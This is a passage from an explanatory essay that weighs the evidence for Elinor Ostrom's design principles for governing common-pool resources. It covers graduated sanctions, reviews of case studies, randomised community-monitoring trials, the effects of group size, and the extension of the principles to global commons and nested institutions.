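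*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of the field, explains how graduated penalties avoid this weakness. In the model, the penalty rises with the number of a person's past offences. A mistake or a false accusation then leads to a small fine, and cooperation can recover. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives a worked example based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's count of past defections adds to later sentences. The count can also fade with time, so that one early mistake does not increase a person's penalties forever.

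In these models, graduated penalties tolerate error better than grim trigger, but that is an easy standard to beat. A fixed fine also tolerates error if people resume cooperating after the offender has paid it. Researchers have to compare graduated penalties with strict ones, in a group that continues afterwards, to find out whether starting low and increasing the penalty helps.

Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared graduated and strict penalties in a laboratory experiment. Participants shared a common-pool resource and could penalise one another. Under the graduated system, the severity of a penalty depended on how often the offender had broken the rules before. Graduated penalties were more effective than strict ones in the long term. The experiment also compared penalty systems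 that participants chose with systems imposed on them, and found only partial evidence that choice improved cooperation. The main result supports principle 5 more directly than the fine books do, although laboratory participants do not depend on the resource for their living or meet the people they have penalised in daily life.

### Do close neighbours need penalties?

One objection to principle 5 is that a community with strong social ties doesn't need formal penalties. A person who cheats may lose friends, help at harvest time and a good name, which can be worth more than a few pennies. Anger may also make people willing to punish a cheat even at some loss to themselves. This is especially likely where people share norms of fairness, according to *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The expected retaliation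 can then make cheating a worse choice than cooperating, even without a court or a guard.

Ostrom agreed that reputation and shared norms mattered, but she did not think they were enough over the long run. The communities she studied had both, and they still spent money and effort on guards and fines. So many communities probably would not have kept doing this for several centuries if it were useless. This evidence is indirect, because none of them dropped its penalties to see what would happen.

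Strong ties can also make enforcement harder. Medieval Valencian farmers had a strict sense of honour, and Glick reports that they were ready to fight over a threat to their water. If the wronged farmer had been responsible for punishing the thief, a stolen turn at the water could have started a feud between families. Small fines from a public court let him respond without violence. The sympathy that kept Yamanoka's inspectors silent could also have protected habitual offenders in a village with less self-restraint.

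### When this kind of enforcement can work

People have to be able to see an offence or its effects. An open sluice gate or a boat on someone else's fishing site is obvious to anyone nearby. It is much harder to tell how much groundwater a neighbour's pump has drawn, so users may need meters and somebody they trust to read them. More expensive monitoring raises C in the inspection game, which increases theft.

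The same people also have to keep dealing with one another. A fine of a few pennies matters to a farmer because his neighbours will remember the offence and may punish the next one more severely. A stranger who takes water once and leaves has no local reputation to lose and will never face the second penalty, so the small fine is just a low price for the water.

Finally, monitors need a reason to catch offenders. In Valencia, the rotation gave them one without a separate reward. A community that depends on paid inspectors has to create that reason deliberately. Field trials have since tested whether outsiders can get villagers to monitor a resource by training and organising them.

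## How good is the evidence in small communities?

Ostrom drew her list mainly from institutions that had lasted, so it might have described those places well but been a poor guide to others. By 2010, other researchers had published enough work on fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems for Cox and colleagues to test the principles on a much wider range of communities.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010) covers 91 studies published after *Governing the Commons*. Two people separately scored each study from 1 (strongly against the principles) to 5 (strongly supportive), and they used the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73, a little below the 4 that meant moderate support. The nine purely theoretical papers were more critical, averaging 2.33, compared with about 3.9 for the 82 with evidence. The scores show how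 favourable each study was to the principles, but not how much difference the principles made.

### Seventy-seven cases

For a closer test, Cox and colleagues took 77 cases from the more detailed studies. They recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed, and whether each of the eleven conditions was present. They left a condition blank if the original author didn't mention it or was too vague. The table gives the number of successes among the cases they could judge.

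| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1A User boundaries | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1B Resource boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2A Local fit | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2B Proportion | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 Collective choice | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4A Monitoring | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4B Accountable monitors | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5 Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
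| 6 Dispute settlement | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7 Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8 Nesting | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Monitors who answer to the users (4B) have the best record. Of the 28 communities that had them, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten that lacked them. If such monitors made no difference, chance would produce a split this favourable less than once in 10,000 tries. However, the comparison covers only 38 of the 77 cases, because in the rest it was unclear whether the community had such monitors or whether it succeeded.

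Nesting has the weakest support of the principles. Of the 40 communities with it, 27 succeeded, compared with four of the 11 without it. Cox and colleagues give a one-sided probability of 0.065 that chance alone would favour nesting at least this much. The more usual two-sided test, which also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction, gives about 0.085. The same change moves resource boundaries from 0.049 to 0.07, past the conventional limit of 0.05. The result for nesting leans in Ostrom's favour, but it is weak evidence for the one principle that explains how small groups could combine to govern a large population.

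The test in the table may be too strict for nesting (principle 8). A village with its own small forest may have no use for a higher layer, yet if it does well without one, it counts against the principle. Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles*, reviewed cases from every inhabited continent and found most of them too small for principle 8 to be relevant.

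### Combinations of conditions

Communities that have one of the conditions tend to have several others, so testing the conditions one at a time cannot show which of them matter. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) returned to 69 of the same cases, leaving out pastures and a few other resources. Teams of three recoded each case using a stricter definition of success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that its users had not had serious problems with conflict or trust.

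By that standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed. The successes met an average of 8.7 of the eleven conditions, and the failures met 4.3. The groups overlapped, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 in each.

Baggio and colleagues' breakdown by resource contradicts their statement that cases with ten or eleven conditions were "always successful". Of the cases with more than nine conditions, all the fisheries succeeded, but only 86 percent of the irrigation systems and 83 percent of the forests did. The number of conditions cleanly separated successes from failures only among the 27 cases in which they could judge all eleven. With fewer than six conditions, 30 percent of the irrigation systems and 20 percent of the forests still succeeded, though none of the fisheries did.

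They then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that went with success. This method records which conditions are present or absent in each case, then uses logic to reduce those patterns to the conditions needed for success. No single condition was enough, and more than one combination worked. Local fit (2A) and proportion between benefits and contributions (2B) stood out because they often occurred together in successes and rarely in failures. Adding graduated sanctions further improved the odds of success.

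Other conditions mattered more for some resources than for others. Clear user boundaries seemed most important where the resource moves, as fish do, and monitoring seemed most important where it stays in place or runs through a canal. For both irrigation systems and forests, one of the successful combinations included every condition except nesting.

These combinations come from only 27 complete cases, while eleven conditions that can each be present or absent allow 2,048 patterns. Fisheries had the largest gaps in the data. In 13 of the 20, the coders could not tell whether the monitors answered to anyone. Baggio and colleagues repeated the analysis twice with all 69 cases, once treating every missing condition as absent and once treating it as present. The successful combinations changed enough that the researchers warned against relying on any particular one. The finding that fit and proportion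 matter held up better than the exact combinations.

### Coders, survivors and the meaning of success

Two teams can code the same case differently. Cox and colleagues had enough information to compare proportion (2B) with success in only 22 of their 77 cases, while Baggio and colleagues, who worked from a subset of those cases, judged the same condition in 51 of 69. Some of the gap arises because Cox and colleagues also had to leave out cases with an unclear outcome, but much of it probably reflects how far each team was willing to infer a rule from a description. After comparing their coding with the earlier one, Baggio and colleagues concluded that the field needed better guidelines. Many of the cases in Cox and colleagues' 2010 review were coded by only one person, although two people scored the studies as a whole.

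The coders also relied on case studies by writers who already knew whether each community had succeeded. An anthropologist who finds a thriving forest may conclude that its rules suit local conditions because the forest is thriving. Local fit is especially prone to this hindsight bias because it is hard to judge without looking at the results. No successful community in the table lacked it. A cow quota or a guard's contract is easier to record without knowing what happened to the pasture.

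Enthusiasm for Ostrom does not seem to explain the favourable results. Of the 91 studies, the 31 that never mentioned her principles averaged 3.97, while the 60 that set out to evaluate them averaged 3.60. The second group included all nine theoretical papers, and without them its average rises to 3.82. The remaining difference is small enough to be chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if believers in the principles had produced the support for them.

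The cases may also over-represent communities that survived, because a village that tried to organise its grazing and gave up within a year leaves little to study. The 77 cases do include many failures, which account for 30 of the 63 where Cox and colleagues could judge user boundaries. Having too many successes in the sample would not by itself make successful communities look better organised than failed ones. The comparison would be biased if researchers overlooked a particular kind of place, such as a village that lives comfortably off its forest with hardly any rules. Moritz's open pastures in Cameroon suggest that such places exist, and a scholar looking for institutions could easily miss them.

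The evidence also depends heavily on how studies define success. Barnett, Partelow and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Success in the Commons*, examined 45 large comparisons and reviews and found seven dimensions of success, including the state of the resource, how people make decisions and the effects on their livelihoods. Most of the 45 used only one dimension, usually a measure of the resource itself, such as its productivity or biodiversity.

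They use an oyster cooperative in Connemara, in the west of Ireland, to show what this can hide. The cooperative did not meet its stated goal of rebuilding the native oyster stocks, and both Cox's team and Baggio's coded it as a failure. But its members also had an unstated aim of keeping fish farms from spreading into important fishing grounds, and they achieved it, so a fisherman there could reasonably call the cooperative a success.

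Endurance is an even less reliable measure, because an unfair or wasteful arrangement can last a long time. Gari and colleagues point out that success should include meeting the users' objectives. They also doubt that the principles can be used to diagnose institutions less than about 15 years old, some of which look fragile only because they have not had time to adapt. Among the cases they collected, those with six or more principles mostly or fully in place had done well. But where the original authors had not assessed the principles, Gari and colleagues relied on the number of principles to judge the outcome, so the association in those cases is partly a result of their method.

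### Good rules or good circumstances?

Even perfect coding of the cases could not show that the rules caused the success. A village with secure land rights and neighbours who trust one another will find it easier to write rules, but it might have looked after its forest without them.

An invented example shows how large a false effect this can produce. Suppose 100 villages have good circumstances and 100 don't. Residents vote on the rules in 90 of the fortunate villages and 20 of the others. Whether or not they hold votes, 90 percent of the fortunate villages succeed and 20 percent of the others do. Overall, 85 of the 110 villages that vote succeed, or 77 percent, compared with 25 of the 90 that don't, or 28 percent. Voting has no effect in this example, but the gap is about the same as the real one for collective choice in the review by Cox and colleagues, 74 percent against 27.

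Some of these circumstances lie outside the village. Gari and colleagues describe the Urbar, a robust system of community forestry in Slovakia that probably disappeared because the country turned socialist. Research on local conditions alone has trouble accounting for such events. *Determinants of Community Participation in Collective Management of Natural Resources*, a systematic review of research on sub-Saharan Africa, acknowledges that wider politics matters but concentrates on local factors because they influence users most directly.

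Cause and effect can also run backwards, which can make a useful rule look harmful. In the Kumaon Himalaya in India, Agrawal and Yadama found that forests were in better condition where villages had employed a guard for more months of the year. Bardhan found more cooperation in irrigation systems that had guards. But in a study of 95 community forests in India, Agrawal and Chhatre found that those with guards were in worse condition. They explained that villagers hired guards because the forest was already in trouble.

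Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because the researchers decide which groups get which rules. Van Klingeren and Buskens tested graduated penalties this way. In *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024), university students foraged for a scarce resource in a simulation. Some groups received guidance based on Ostrom's principles for restorative justice, meaning penalties intended to repair the damage and bring the offender back into cooperation. The guidance helped inexperienced groups devise wiser ways to enforce their rules. Researchers have to go to villages to test rules on people who depend on the resource.

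### Assigning monitors at random

The largest field test of any of the principles is a set of six coordinated trials, published in 2021 as *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues randomly assigned 400 communities to a monitoring programme and compared them with 347 that did not receive it. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have been similar in trust, wealth and the state of the resource at the start, apart from chance differences.

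| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Urban surface water | Pollution from residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Felling by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
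| Uganda | Forest | Felling by residents | 60 | 50 |

In most countries the programme began with community workshops that residents ran jointly with outside organisations, usually charities. Local people were trained and paid to monitor the resource. They reported on it every month or quarter for at least a year, and the results went to their neighbours through posters, leaflets or meetings.

Combining the six trials, Slough and colleagues found that monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased people's satisfaction with it and knowledge about it. Purohit, in a brief of the same title for the research network EGAP, adds that the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. The researchers also asked residents whether they disapproved of damaging the resource and would help to protect it. This sense of stewardship did not change consistently, rising in Liberia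 and falling in Peru. Purohit reports that the researchers attributed the difference to each country's existing institutions.

Ostrom's theory is that monitoring works partly by reassuring people that their neighbours are following the rules. The trials raise a question about this because monitoring reduced use without generally increasing people's commitment to stewardship, which could happen if it mainly made them afraid of being caught.

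In five of the countries, at least 80 percent of the communities assigned to monitoring carried it out in every quarter of the year. The exception was Brazil, where the local partners had a weaker presence and the measuring instruments did not work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were also less likely to take up monitoring if their leaders, or residents in general, had difficulty coordinating. An outside organisation can pay for training and equipment, but a village that has trouble coordinating will still find it hard to keep a monitoring programme going.

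### Fewer trees lost here, more lost there

The Ugandan trial comes closest to testing the condition with the best record in the 2010 review, that monitors belong to the community or answer to it (4B). Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), in *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, studied 110 villages with legal rights to manage a forest. These villages lacked 4B, but most of Ostrom's other principles were already fully or partly in place, including clear boundaries, graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes. Three-quarters of the villages had monitoring at least once a week, mostly by outsiders. Residents volunteered to monitor in only 8 percent of villages.

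In each village with the programme, six residents walked set paths into the forest every month, recorded felled trees, cut branches, grazing animals and charcoal-making, and presented the results at a village meeting. The programme clearly reached people, since 74 percent of households said somebody had measured the forest, compared with 28 percent in the other villages. Attendance at meetings about the forest was 49 percent, compared with 37 percent in the other villages.

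Yet overall forest use did not fall measurably. The researchers measured it with two indexes, one combining satellite images with counts on the ground and the other combining satellite images with household surveys. The estimated effect on each was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The satellite images also showed that the areas monitors patrolled lost 0.2 percent of their forest, compared with 0.4 percent in equivalent areas elsewhere. This saved about 450 square metres per village, roughly the size of a basketball court, but the result did not hold up in one of the statistical checks. In less closely watched forest nearby, including forest beside neighbouring villages, the programme was associated with an additional loss of about 12,600 square metres per village.

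Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that fear of penalties drove some villagers to cut wood elsewhere. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the extra loss was 28 times the saving. But even a partial shift is a problem for a principle that people apply one village at a time. If a village protects its own forest because its woodcutters move to someone else's, researchers who measure only the protected forest will count that as a success.

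Defenders of principle 4B can fairly reply that the researchers paid the monitors, whereas Ostrom's irrigators and herders paid or supervised their own. Uganda's National Forest Authority still imposed most formal penalties. A year is also a short time for people to learn to trust a new institution, and none of the six trials can show what happens once the payments stop. The trials tested whether outsiders can add one missing part to an existing system, not what happens when users build the whole system themselves. That may be impossible to assign at random, since users who must follow an experimenter's plan are not governing themselves.

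### Who benefits within the village

Critics such as Cleaver and Skjølsvold accept that real participation would help, but they worry about assemblies and committees that exist only in form while local elites or outside officials make the decisions. In such cases, "the village" may mean a few powerful families. Cox and colleagues took this criticism seriously, and it affects how far we can trust a coder's note that collective choice was "present".

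Penalties, too, can exist only on paper. Ghate and Nagendra studied three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra. All three had graduated sanctions in their rules, but only the successful one strictly enforced them.

An elite can capture a commons without ruining the resource. Barnett and colleagues cite Mawlyngbna, also in India, where the institutions were robust and the forest was in good condition, but the community was unequal. It would count as a model in a study that measured success by the condition of the forest, and most of the 45 comparisons they reviewed did not address power or specify whose success they were measuring. The same question applies to Törbel, one of Ostrom's own cases, where 60 men signed the code of 1531 on behalf of some of the village.

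One answer is that elite capture violates the principles on collective choice (3) and proportion (2B), so it isn't evidence against them. There is also some evidence that genuine participation helps both the users and the forest. Persha and colleagues found that forests were more likely to support both good local livelihoods and a wide range of tree species where users helped make the rules.

This defence makes the principle impossible to disprove if researchers count participation as genuine only when the outcome is fair. They need to measure participation separately, for example by recording who attends meetings and whether a vote has ever gone against the headman. The Ugandan trial shows how easily some people can be left out unintentionally. Village leaders helped to recruit the monitors, who had to be literate and numerate and have a mobile phone. These requirements were sensible, but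 they could have excluded some of the poorest residents, who may have had the most to lose from stricter monitoring of firewood collection.

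## Why might the principles stop working as a group grows?

Most of this evidence comes from groups of a few dozen to a few thousand users. Larger groups differ from these in several ways, which don't necessarily occur together, and each makes a different principle harder to apply.

### What changes with size

Olson's point about shrinking shares applies to governing as well as to paying. Any of the 60 men who signed Törbel's code of 1531 might well have cast a deciding vote, but a member of a group of 5 million almost never will, and so has less reason to help make the rules (principle 3) or look for offenders (4A). How much this matters depends on what the group wants. Esteban and Ray found that even where the burden of extra effort rises less steeply than in their main result, larger groups do better if enough of the prize is public, meaning that members don't have to divide it.

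Monitoring doesn't have to get harder as a group grows if, as at Valencia, each farmer has a neighbour waiting for the water. But many offences have no such witness. Hagen and Crombez (2018), in *Governance of the global commons*, note that consumers cannot see the damage their purchases cause, while companies can see it but have little reason to tell them. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, were more hopeful, because tracking devices and the internet let large groups monitor one another. Such tools make monitoring easier, but they don't give anyone a reason to do it. Large groups also make principle 4B harder to meet, since few members will know how well a guard does the job.

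Members of a large group are less likely to meet again. Suppose a person deals with ten others a day, picked at random. In a village of 600, he will deal with any particular neighbour about six times a year. In a population of 5 million, his chance of dealing with a particular person even once a year is less than one in a thousand. A small first fine (principle 5) then deters much less, unless the people an offender deals with next can look up his record. Real dealings are less random than this, and Wu et al. (2020) point out in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* that people also cooperate with strangers on a large scale. Repeated meetings therefore cannot be the only thing that makes cooperation possible.

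Larger groups usually contain more kinds of people. Irrigators who all grow the same crop can agree without much trouble on what a fair turn at the water is. When a brewery and a town draw on the same river, it is harder to write rules that suit everyone's conditions (2A), to match benefits to contributions (2B) and to settle disputes (6). But a larger group isn't always more diverse. A million rice growers may have more in common than a dozen households split between those who want to fish in a lake and those who want to drain it.

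Agreeing on rules takes longer too. If each of 60 citizens speaks for five minutes, the meeting lasts five hours. With 15,000 citizens, it would last 52 days without a break. Large groups therefore have to elect representatives, and most members take part in changing the rules (principle 3) only by choosing who will do it for them.

Finally, size affects how easily people can leave. A farmer at Valencia couldn't move his land to another canal, so he had to live with his reputation. In *Design principles for global commons*, Paul Stern (2011) of the US National Research Council points out that a global corporation can avoid many of the costs of ruining a resource by moving to another jurisdiction, resource or line of business. This weakens both boundaries (1A) and penalties (5), because the offender may be gone before the second fine. Nobody can leave the atmosphere, but no group can expel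 anyone from it either, so a group can't use the threat of banishment.

### Do middle-sized groups do best?

Very small groups also struggle, mainly because they lack money and labour. In a 2001 article on forest councils in the Indian Himalaya, Agrawal and Goyal argued that medium-sized groups might therefore be best at organising monitoring. A small village may not be able to afford a guard, while a large one may find it too hard to keep people out or collect what members owe.

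An invented example shows how these two pressures can favour the middle. Suppose a guard costs 300 a year and each household owes 10. If everyone paid, 30 households would be enough. But suppose it is easier to avoid paying in a crowd, so that the share of households that don't pay equals the number of households divided by 400. A group of n households then collects

10 × n × (1 − n ÷ 400).

The money collected covers the guard's wages only if the group has between 33 and 367 households. A group of 20 collects 190, a group of 200 collects 1,000, and a group of 380 collects only 190. A cheaper guard or more honest neighbours would widen the range, so the argument doesn't establish one best size for every commons.

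Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, objected that earlier work, including Agrawal and Goyal's, had plotted cooperation against group size without controlling for other influences. They studied the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China, home to about 4,900 people. Under a conservation programme that began in 2001 and banned logging, the reserve's administration paid local households to monitor parcels of forest. It assigned each parcel to between 1 and 16 households, which could not choose their parcel or partners but could decide how to patrol. If inspectors found illegal logging, every household in the group lost part of its payment, unless the households had reported the culprit.

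Among 156 households, those in groups of eight or nine put in the most work, about nine days a year each. A similar curve for forest cover, based on satellite maps of 151 parcels, peaked at nine households, with a gain of 15.8 percent between 2001 and 2007. The same curve implies gains of about 9 percent for a parcel with one household and 11 percent for a parcel with 16.

Yang and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects, which they estimated from 113 households. An additional household in the group raised the probability of free-riding by 15 percent. It also strengthened enforcement within the group by 10 percent, apparently because a free-rider would fall out with more people, and strong enforcement cut free-riding by 52 percent. If we multiply the last two figures, better enforcement cancels only a little over a third of the increase in free-riding, so on these averages free-riding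 keeps rising with group size. A peak would require the balance between the two effects to shift as groups grow. Yang and colleagues propose that it does, but this can't be determined from the averages.

The forest result is also less secure than the result for work, because both of its terms for group size are only about twice their standard errors. The administration did not assign groups at random either. It gave distant parcels to larger groups and paid them slightly more, although Yang and colleagues found that neither distance nor payment explained the curve. The state paid the households and inspected their work, and the households had not formed the groups themselves. Groups of nine may work well for patrolling a panda forest under those conditions, but the study included no group larger than 16, so it cannot show at what size self-governance breaks down.

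In *Group size in social-ecological systems*, Casari and Tagliapietra (2018) studied hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that managed forests and pastures in common. Between the 13th and 19th centuries, the region's population more than doubled, but the average community stayed about the same size. When a community grew too large, it split into two or more independent ones, according to Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation*. The usual size was similar for forest and pasture, which suggests that the limit came from the people rather than the land. Casari and Tagliapietra suggest that limits on individual cognition and the difficulty of making decisions together may explain it. They studied only communities that worked well, so their records cannot show that a village that refused to split would have failed, but people who depended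 on a commons for their living repeatedly chose not to run a bigger one.

Comparisons without this kind of history can easily mislead. In *Market access and community size influence pastoral management*, a study of high pastures in Bolivia, herds from larger communities spent more time grazing. This could be a sign of overuse, but larger pastures also supported larger communities and could sustain more grazing.

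Some evidence suggests that social distance matters as well as group size. Stern cites American energy-saving programmes from around 1980, some of which did better when a community group or town-owned utility ran them than when a larger, more remote organisation ran similar ones.

### When the group is everyone

Ostrom and colleagues listed six difficulties in moving from local resources to global ones. One is the number of people, which has grown from 6 billion in 1999 to more than 8 billion now and makes it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them. A second is that differences in culture, and in wealth between industrialised and poorer countries, make it harder to find common interests. A third is that biodiversity and the climate affect each other in more complicated ways than a forest and a pasture do. A fourth is that conditions are changing so fast that lessons from experience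 go out of date.

The fifth difficulty is that global rules require unanimous consent. A treaty binds only the governments that accept it, so a government can hold out for special privileges before it joins. Suppose each of 200 governments independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a draft. A majority vote would almost certainly pass it, but the chance that all 200 accept is only 13 percent. With five governments it would be 95 percent. Having more governments therefore makes unanimity much harder to reach, but the need for it comes from national sovereignty. Village commons without official recognition have the same problem on a small scale.

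The sixth is that there is only one globe to experiment with. If ten valleys try different forest rules, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of ruining its forest, the chance that all ten forests are lost is about six in a million. Valleys that keep their forests can teach the others, and people from a ruined valley may be able to move. If humanity makes one attempt to manage a single global forest with the same odds, the chance of losing it is 30 percent. Ostrom and colleagues still thought local successes offered starting points for global cooperation, which they said would need communication and trust "broad and deep beyond precedent, but not beyond possibility".

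### Is the problem the same at every scale?

Ostrom had earlier made a more optimistic case with the political scientist Michael McGinnis, in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* (1992). They gave three reasons why research on small commons is relevant to international cooperation. Many local and global problems are alike in substance. Their underlying logic is also similar, so the principles behind successful cooperation should be too. And a global regime that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last.

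The third reason is persuasive, but it concerns what a global regime must not destroy, and a regime could leave every village commons intact and still fail. The second is right that the inspection game works the same way for two countries as for two farmers, but the outcome may differ because the effort of monitoring and the benefit of catching a rule-breaker can both change as a group grows.

McGinnis and Ostrom's case is stronger if the participants are governments. There are only about 200 of them, far fewer than the farms around Murcia, and they deal with one another constantly. But a government that promises to cut pollution has to get millions of people and companies to pollute less, whereas a farmer who promises to close his gate can do it himself.

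The biologist David Sloan Wilson came to the question through evolution. In the 1960s most of his colleagues rejected group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups with it do better than groups without it. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Wilson sees the same pessimism in Hardin's article and describes himself as one of a very small group of heretics who wanted to reconsider group selection. In 2013 he, Ostrom and Michael Cox, lead author of the 2010 review, argued that the design principles apply to almost any group whose members must cooperate, and also to relations between groups.

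In a simple example, each cooperator spends 1 to produce a benefit of 5, which the whole group shares equally, and free-riders spend nothing.

| Group | Each cooperator earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cooperators, 2 free-riders | 3 | 4 |
| 2 cooperators, 8 free-riders | 0 | 1 |
| Both groups merged | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Free-riders do better within each group, but across the two separate groups the average cooperator earns 2.4 and the average free-rider 1.6, because most cooperators live among other cooperators. Cooperation can spread if people copy successful behaviour or if success helps the richer group grow. Merging the groups removes this advantage. A fine of 2 for free-riding would restore it, leaving cooperators with 1.5 and free-riders with 0.5. On this view, the design principles make cooperating more rewarding than free-riding inside a group, and they should work at any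 scale where people can apply them.

### Does cooperation need a rival group?

How would a group that includes everyone come to adopt such a fine? Waring, Wood and Szathmáry argue in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (2024) that competition between groups has driven much of the growth of cooperation within them. Fierce rivalry between gangs of lobster fishers, for example, seems to have strengthened cooperation inside each gang. Societies with better ways of using their environment grew, and rules to protect that environment came later, once a society had reached the necessary size. That is why fines for pollution are stronger within nations than between them.

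By this reasoning, the rules needed to look after a whole planet would evolve through competition among many planet-sized societies, but there is only one planet. Waring and colleagues call this the population structure problem. Nations and companies still compete with one another, which rewards those that extract more. Countries with higher human development emit more carbon per person, and large companies with more revenue emit more in total. Waring and colleagues fear that competition over resources could grow into open conflict, though they say there isn't yet enough evidence to judge how realistic that is.

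Waring and colleagues' correlations show that nations benefit from burning fuel. Selection between groups would also require frugal nations to disappear and others to replace them, which the correlations don't show. They describe the evidence for this kind of selection as mostly case studies.

Groups can also develop good rules without competing against a rival. The water producers of Los Angeles built their institutions because they could see seawater seeping into their wells, without waiting for worse-run basins to fail. Waring and colleagues accept that their models leave out foresight. They also acknowledge that global agreements already exist, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and that stopping climate change takes far less cooperation than merging humanity into a single superorganism. The part of their argument that remains is that global cooperation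 has to succeed without help from competition between groups, and often despite it.

The case made by Wilson, Ostrom and Cox still has a gap, because the fine of 2 works in the merged group only if somebody can impose it, and a free-rider whose consent is necessary will refuse. A village can outvote him, but the world's governments mostly cannot outvote one another, so they have to make joining more attractive or staying out less attractive.

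### Stern's revised list

The herders in Hardin's example and the people who overused resources in the local cases suffered the damage themselves, so they had a reason to agree on limits. Stern pointed out that with climate change, much of the harm falls on people in other countries or future generations. The harm is also a by-product of activities such as travelling or keeping warm, and is easy for those responsible to overlook. A larger group could lack this motive for restraint even if it solved every problem caused by its size.

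Stern went through Ostrom's principles one by one and judged how far each applied to global resources.

| Ostrom's principle | Stern's version |
|---|---|
| 1 Boundaries | He drops this, because drawing a boundary around a global resource or its users means little. |
| 2 Local fit | This possibly applies. Carbon budgets lasting about 40 years, for example, would suit a gas whose effects are so long-lasting better than a target for a single year. |
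| 3 Collective choice | The range of interested and affected parties should participate meaningfully in making rules. |
| 4 Monitoring | Monitors should be independent and answer to the interested and affected parties. |
| 5 and 6 Sanctions and disputes | He keeps both, but they are harder to apply when the parties live under different legal systems or in different centuries. |
| 7 Right to organise | Higher authorities should delegate power as needed and supply knowledge and other resources. |
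| 8 Nesting | He keeps this, but warns that it can backfire. |

Stern's wording for principle 3 replaces users with everyone affected, since the people whom climate change harms most may burn very little fuel. For principle 4, he wants monitors who are independent of the largest polluters. Ostrom's irrigators could safely watch one another because each wanted the others to keep the rules, but the largest polluters, who can best measure their own emissions, have an incentive to underreport them. Monitoring also has to be global, or a company can move the damaging activity abroad. Even then, people may disagree about who is responsible, because counting the fuel each country burns gives a very different answer from counting the fuel used to produce the goods it consumes.

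Stern also added four principles: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation, plan for institutions to change, and use several types of institution. The first two replace the kind of knowledge that Törbel's cattle owners got from their cows' milk, since no one can judge the state of the climate from everyday experience. Waiting to learn from mistakes is also dangerous because carbon dioxide affects the climate for at least a thousand years.

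Stern also proposed the revised list for the risks of emerging technologies, which he treated as hazards that people hold in common. For both these risks and global commons, the list has less evidence behind it than Ostrom's original. Ostrom compared successes with failures, but global commons offer few successes to compare, so Stern had to reason from the local cases and from research on subjects such as public participation.

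Stern's warning about nesting comes from the same split between those who cause harm and those who suffer it. A village that overgrazes its own mountain pasture suffers the damage itself, but a province or company that governs itself may write rules that suit its members and shift the harm onto everyone else. Stern therefore thought that higher levels of governance might have to restrict local autonomy in some respects, or give local groups a reason to govern in the wider interest.

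## How is nesting meant to carry self-governance to larger populations?

Principle 8 would avoid many of the problems of size by keeping groups small. Millions of people would govern themselves in units where members can watch one another, and larger bodies would handle only what those units cannot. Studies of small communities give this principle weak statistical support, so the case for it rests mainly on how nesting works and on the places where people have tried it.

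Olson also argued, in *The Logic of Collective Action*, that a large group can act if it is a "federal" one, made up of small groups that each have a reason to join the others. People in a small group care what the rest think of them, so the group can pressure them to contribute. If a federation offers the small groups a useful service, they have a reason to use that pressure on its behalf.

Nesting changes the arithmetic in Olson's argument. In the earlier example, 5 million people would each gain 20 cents from a rule, so nobody would pay the $100 needed to secure it. If the same people belong to 500 associations of 10,000 members, each association's share of the gain is $2,000, so it would benefit even if it paid the whole $100, or one cent per member. The association still has to collect that cent, and a member who doesn't pay benefits from the rule anyway. The free-rider problem has moved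 from the nation to the association, which helps only if people there notice who hasn't paid. They may not notice in an association of 10,000, so it might itself be made up of 100 groups of 100.

### Nine irrigation societies and one dam

Ostrom warned that a large irrigation system may not last if it has rules at only one level. A fair rota on one ditch is useless if farmers on the ditch above take all the water. One of her long-lasting cases, a federation in the Philippines, shows how people can divide the work between levels. In 1980, its 431 shareholders belonged to nine irrigation societies, called zanjeras, with 20 to 73 members each. Many farmers belonged to more than one. Each society elected its own head, kept its own accounts and shared out water among its fields. For work on the smaller canals, each society split into teams of five to ten people.

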